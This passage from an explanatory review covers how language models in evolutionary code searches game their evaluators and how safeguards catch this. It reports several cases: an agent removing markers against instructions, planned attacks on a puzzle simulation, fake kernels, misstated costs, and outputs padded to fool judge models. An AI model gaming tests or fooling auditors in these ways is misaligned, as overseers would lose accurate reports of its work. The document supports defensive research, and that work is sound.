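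Two of the four runs had the exploit, so a low rate of careless errors is enough to explain it. The model in the longer run also damaged locked code with no obvious benefit, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to five. This suggests it was editing carelessly rather than looking for a way around the token limit. The model was fairly small and ran with its reasoning switched off.

The guards in the logic puzzle are the clearest evidence that a model can plan an exploit rather than reach it through selection alone. The model that wrote AlphaEvolve's variants noted that the cheap models playing the guards were the main obstacle. It then proposed to stop playing by the puzzle's rules and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". A model's stated reasons can be inaccurate, but the questions that followed closely matched this plan. Selection still mattered, because the scores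 showed which attempts worked best.

Another case in the same study could have arisen without such a plan. The oracle sometimes revealed the hidden function in response to questions put in a certain way. A program could have sent such a question by chance, scored well and become a parent. The published account does not include the model's notes for this game, so it does not show whether or when the model began to do this on purpose.

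The DGM's agent 114 is harder to classify. It removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone, which could suggest intent. But a comment in its new code describes the change as a move from text markers to a structured format, an improvement a programmer might make for ordinary reasons. Exploits were more frequent when agents could see the detection functions, which is better evidence of aiming at the score. Seeing the functions does not change how the search selects agents, so it must have affected the edits the models wrote. The models may have used the functions as a guide to what would score well, but without figures it is hard to tell how strong the effect was.

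Neither explanation requires the model to want a high score as a person might. A model told to improve a number may treat the evaluator's weaknesses as part of the problem, as a programmer does when tuning code for a benchmark. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade a test even though they could not plan.

How to prevent an exploit depends partly on whether it is accidental or the model was looking for it. Hiding the scoring code will not stop accidental exploits, which can appear even if the model knows nothing about the evaluator. If a model is looking for exploits, hiding the code may help, and its notes may give a warning. Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger reasoning models, which they expect to be more likely to respect a rule that the software does not enforce. They did not test this, and the logic puzzle suggests that a model that reasons well can also work out where the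 evaluator is weak. Checking the output works against both kinds of exploit. For example, a token count catches a program that keeps too many tokens, whether or not the model intended the exploit.

### What the cases show about frequency

These reports show that exploits occur in many kinds of search, but not how often. Researchers are more likely to write about a surprising exploit than about a run where nothing went wrong. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved, and checked their accuracy. But they selected anecdotes that were surprising and important, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common exploits are.

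The reports also over-represent exploits that are easy to notice. A rule that discards 88% of the cache with almost no loss of accuracy looks suspicious, as does a score that mathematicians have proved impossible or a kernel that runs 150 times as fast. A program that secretly kept 20% of the cache instead of 12% might have gained a few points and looked like ordinary progress.

Even a careful count of exploits applies only to the searches it covers. Two of the four shorter cache runs produced the exploit, but four runs are too few for a reliable estimate. Two of the three runs in the longer experiment stalled before saving any results. The third produced its exploit at step 1,264, so the same search would have shown no exploit if it had stopped at step 1,000.

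Oved and colleagues' 600 runs give better figures because they include the runs without exploits, and there the rate depended heavily on the task.

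## How searches are guarded against gaming

An evaluator is easiest to fix before a search starts. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents, without showing them the scoring code. The models passed 409 of the tasks (22%) without doing the work. A repaired evaluator may also reject honest solutions, so the researchers check that it still accepts them.

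AlphaEvolve's critique agent looks for similar flaws before each run, but new exploits often appear once the search begins. Searches therefore also need safeguards while they run.

### Limits on what the model may edit

The first safeguard is to limit which code the model can change. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems from computer-systems research and found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model rewrote whole files than when it made small edits (diffs). They describe two cases but give no rates.

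One case came from PRISM, here the task of placing language models on chips with limited memory. A rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Looking up the limit then caused an error, but the new program caught it and carried on without a limit. In the other case, the model was supposed to improve only the function that picks routes for sending data between cloud regions. Its rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

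Small edits keep each variant close to its parent, so the search may miss a very different design. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with diffs and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing from the file any code that doesn't need to evolve.

Cheng and colleagues say that using diffs would have protected the memory limit, because the variable that sets it can be placed outside the editable block. But the system in that case, OpenEvolve, did not enforce the block when Poudel and colleagues used it, so a diff might have deleted the variable too.

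Even an enforced lock doesn't prevent exploits in the code that the model is allowed to change. Cheng and colleagues found one in a load balancer for a mixture-of-experts model, a language model made of many smaller networks ("experts") that uses only a few of them for each token. The balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which chips to put them on, so that the chips share the work evenly. One evolved version scored well because it gave zero weight to 97% of the experts and so had little work left to balance.

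Assigning weights is the balancer's job, so restricting edits could not have prevented this. The researchers instead made the evaluator require at least one copy of every expert. The best balancer they report spreads the work as evenly as an unpublished version from a leading AI company, and takes 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

### Settings restored at run time

An evaluator can also let the model edit everything and then overwrite the parts that matter. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. The trained model must reach a *loss* of 3.28 on test text (a lower loss means better predictions).

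A program could cheat by training on the test text or by replacing the loss function with one that always returns a low number. To prevent this, the evaluator restores its own training data, test data, test passage length and loss function when each program runs. It also blocks changes to the code that controls which text the model can see when it predicts the next token.

In a run of about 900 programs, OpenAI's o3 cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. Its main change, storing some large matrices at lower precision, was ordinary engineering. Jin and colleagues do not report how many exploits the restored settings stopped. The method also rules out legitimate improvements to the loss calculation, which they accept because a false loss function would be easy to write.

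Restoring the settings doesn't help if the score itself is flawed. In this search, lower scores were better, and the formula was

*score = average time per training step × final loss*

Suppose one program takes 1,750 steps of 0.1 seconds and reaches a loss of 3.28, while another takes 3,500 steps at the same speed and reaches 3.10. The second takes twice as long but gets the better score, 0.310 against 0.328. The paper does not list the number of steps among the restored settings, but it compares the final programs by total training time, so this flaw could have misdirected the search without producing a false record.

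### Audits before a variant becomes a parent

A second model can read a variant's code after it has been scored and before the search builds on it. In Vesper, a search system from the Japanese company NEC, a separate agent inspects each scored program, and Vesper bars any program that the agent flags as an exploit from becoming a parent.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (May 2026) tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square. A cheap model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, did all the auditing. Every run had the same budget of 40 million tokens, and the table combines two runs of each version:

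| Model writing the programs | Could it look up past attempts? | Programs, no audit | Programs, with audit | Share flagged | Best valid score, no audit | Best valid score, with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 742 | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | 101 | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
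| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 90 | 87 | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

With the stronger model, the audited runs produced about a quarter fewer programs. According to the paper's text, the audit improved this model's results, but the paper's table shows a tie and a loss. Two runs are too few to settle whether the audit helped. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the share of programs that the auditor flagged, 16.6%, may differ from the share that were exploits.

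Without the audit, the top recorded scores exceeded ten billion. A much cheaper check would have caught those. The circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed

*√(26/π) ≈ 2.88*

The researchers removed every score above 3 after the unaudited runs. An audit is more useful for catching exploits that produce believable scores, such as letting circles overlap slightly.

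#### Why the timing matters

Rejecting an exploit at the end of a search keeps people from using it but does not recover the budget used on it. Suppose a search makes 40 variants in each of 100 rounds, and an exploit appears in round 20. If it spreads as in the earlier tournament example, it takes over by round 28, and nearly all of the remaining 2,880 variants descend from it. Rejecting it in round 20 would have wasted only one variant.

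By the end of three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited, the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the archive. They had no good program to fall back on, so they dropped those runs from the comparison.

An auditor that checks every generation can also afford to miss some copies. Since an exploit's share roughly doubles each round at first, an auditor that catches a share *d* of the copies reduces the growth per round to

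*2 × (1 − d)*

At 40% detection the exploit still grows by a fifth each round, but at 60% it shrinks by a fifth each round and dies out. These figures assume the auditor's misses are independent. If the auditor cannot recognize a trick, it will miss every copy, and the trick will spread more easily because the auditor has removed its competitors. A search that keeps its whole archive may also choose one missed copy as a parent many times.

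#### How accurate model auditors are

The best figures on detecting cheating come from coding agents outside evolutionary search. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming-contest problems in folders where cheating was easy, and had people review the suspicious solutions. GPT-5, used as an auditor, missed two of 12 known cases (16.7%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

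False alarms matter more when exploits are rare. If 100 of 10,000 variants contain an exploit, an auditor with METR's rates would catch 83 and miss 17. It would also flag 455 variants without exploits, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. A search can usually lose 5% of its exploit-free variants, but a person confirming every flag would have to read 538 programs.

Requiring two auditors to agree reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read 453 fast kernels that had already passed other checks. Both models flagged six, GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, and Claude alone flagged another eight. The researchers judged four of the six to be real exploits and two to be legitimate optimisations. The eight that only Claude flagged contained wrong algebra, although their answers stayed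 within the allowed error.

One of the four "real" exploits is debatable. The kernel multiplies a row of numbers together one at a time and stops when the running product reaches zero, because every later product will also be zero. The shortcut is correct unless an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row.

Some searches check candidates for errors before running the evaluator, to save testing time. A kernel search from Sakana AI writes eight kernels per generation, has models check them for three kinds of error, and tests the best four on a chip (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The checks were right 73% to 82% of the time, on sets where guessing would score 50%, and raised the share of kernels that worked by up to 30%.

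These checks look for faulty code, so they can miss exploits where the code is correct but the task is badly designed. When Lange and colleagues removed exploitable tasks from the benchmark, the average speed-up of their kernels fell from 3.13× to 1.49×.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses a similar check when training a model to do machine-learning tasks. Some of its early models shuffled the sample answers and submitted them as solutions. A judge model now reads each program first, and any program it flags gets a negative reward without being run.

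A search or training process can also learn to fool the auditor. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led a judge model to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this. Rainbow Teaming replaced a judge that scored each prompt with one that compared prompts, which Dharna and colleagues report was harder to fool. Removing comments from code before judging it would also block the trick seen in ACES.

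### Held-out tests and repeated runs

A held-out test catches variants that work only on the inputs used for selection. KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems, normally tests kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem is to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. Because the test contained no negative numbers, the kernel passed, with an apparent speed-up of 374 times.

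Zhang, Yu and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the false ReLU. The hidden tests affected results on 11.6% of the problems, and the researchers could run them on kernels the models had already written. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which is slower than PyTorch, but more of that drop came from comparing the kernels with a faster PyTorch setting than from the hidden tests.

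A kernel can still pass if the hidden tests share a flaw with the original ones. One kernel should have multiplied each number in a large table by a value for its column, but it used the value for its row. The final answer was an average over about a billion random entries, so the error barely changed it. All four sets of inputs were random in this way, so the kernel passed every test.

*EvilGenie* found the same weakness in contest problems. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Three solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code used shortcuts that passed both the visible and hidden tests, because neither set covered the cases where the shortcuts failed. Legitimate solutions can also fail hidden tests. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, three were legitimate but too slow, and one had missed an unusual case.

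Hiding information from the model can also help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompts for the four exploited problems, and the models then wrote kernels without those faults. They did not do this for the whole benchmark because it required writing new descriptions by hand. Hiding the checking functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents made exploits less frequent but did not prevent them.

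Rerunning a variant corrects for luck but not for a flaw in the evaluator, so the second run needs a new check. For example, Oved and colleagues' re-execution audit worked because it also counted the transactions.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A proof can cover every possible input, so a variant can't pass by working only on the tested ones. The evaluator still has to reject proofs that add a false assumption or leave a step blank, both of which Lean allows during drafting.

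The checker cannot tell whether someone asked for a proof of the right statement. Gabor and colleagues recount an old case from GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing programs. Its task was to sort a list, and it returned an empty list, because the test checked only that the output was in order. A proof checker would accept a proof of the same incomplete statement:

*For every list L, the output of sort(L) is in order.*

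An empty list is always in order, so the statement is true of the useless program. The full statement needs a second requirement:

*The output contains the same items as L, each the same number of times.*

People therefore have to read the statement carefully, but it is usually much shorter than the program or the proof. The main difficulty is finding the proof. AlphaProof could not find one for AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets in four and five dimensions. Many useful qualities, such as whether a report is well written, cannot be expressed as an exact statement to prove. Jin and colleagues suggest combining proof checkers with model judges in future searches on unsolved mathematical problems, but have not tested the idea.

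### Sandboxes and stored lineages

A sandbox runs a variant in isolation, so that a crash or harmful command does not affect other systems. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, used one so that faulty kernels would not crash the training process. But a kernel could still pass by leaving part of PyTorch's answer unchanged in reused memory. The developers fixed this by running the kernel before PyTorch.

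Vesper uses Git, which tracks changes to code, to give each agent its own working folder. This prevents agents from overwriting one another's files, and four agents working at once ran 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one. A separate folder is a weaker barrier than a full sandbox because it does not by itself block access to the network or the rest of the computer. Vesper's starting folder also contains the evaluation code, which an agent can read.

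If a search stores the lineage of each variant, a reviewer who finds an exploit can restart from the parent of the first variant that contained it. Because Poudel and colleagues had saved their programs, they could go back to a cache rule without the exploit instead of repeating a search that took about a week.

Oved and colleagues recommend storing for each variant a number that shows how much of the task it did, as PRISM's logs do, so that auditors don't have to run the programs again.

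Letting the agents read the records may be less helpful. When GPT-5.2-codex could look up past attempts in Vesper, the auditor flagged about twice the share of its programs. With only two runs, it is unclear whether the records caused the increase.

### Two exploits compared

Two exploits from Oved and colleagues' audit show how the safeguards differ. One is the schedule that contained only three of 300 transactions, and the other is the Cloudcast data-transfer plan whose stated cost was wrong.

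The Cloudcast evaluator gave each program the price of every link in the network, but it calculated the cost from the link data in the program's own plan. Suppose a plan sends 1,000 gigabytes over a link that costs 9 cents a gigabyte. The true cost is $90, but if the plan lists the price as 1 cent, the evaluator records $10. All the data still arrives, so a check on deliveries finds nothing wrong.

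Oved and colleagues did not test most of these safeguards, so much of the table is inference from how each one works:

| Safeguard | Schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | Plan that misstates its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on editing | No help, because the model is supposed to edit the scheduling code | No help, because the false price is in the program's normal output |
| Restored settings | No help if they restore only the list of transactions | Works if the evaluator puts the original prices back before calculating the bill |
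| Audit by a model | Likely to work, since the code visibly leaves out most of the job | Less likely to work, since the auditor must know which prices the evaluator uses |
| Held-out tests with the same scoring | No help, because leaving out transactions raises the score on any list | No help, because a program can lower the prices in any network |
| Running it again | Works only if the new run counts transactions | Gives the same false cost unless the new run uses the original prices |
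| Proof checker | Works if the statement requires every transaction exactly once | Works if the statement defines cost by the original prices |
| Sandbox | No help | No help |
| Stored lineage | Shows a sudden jump to about five times the baseline | Shows a much smaller gain, which is easier to overlook |

The false cost raised one search method's lead over independent sampling only from 5% to 8%, which could easily pass for real progress. Two rules in the evaluator would stop both exploits before either could become a parent:

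```
reject the schedule unless it contains all 300 transactions exactly once
cost = sum of (data sent over each link × its price in the original network)
```

Both rules take little work to apply to every variant, but someone has to know to add them to the evaluator. One rule would not have been enough. When Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs from their Gemini 2.5 Flash runs, all 118 schedules were complete, but three of the Cloudcast plans listed the wrong cost.
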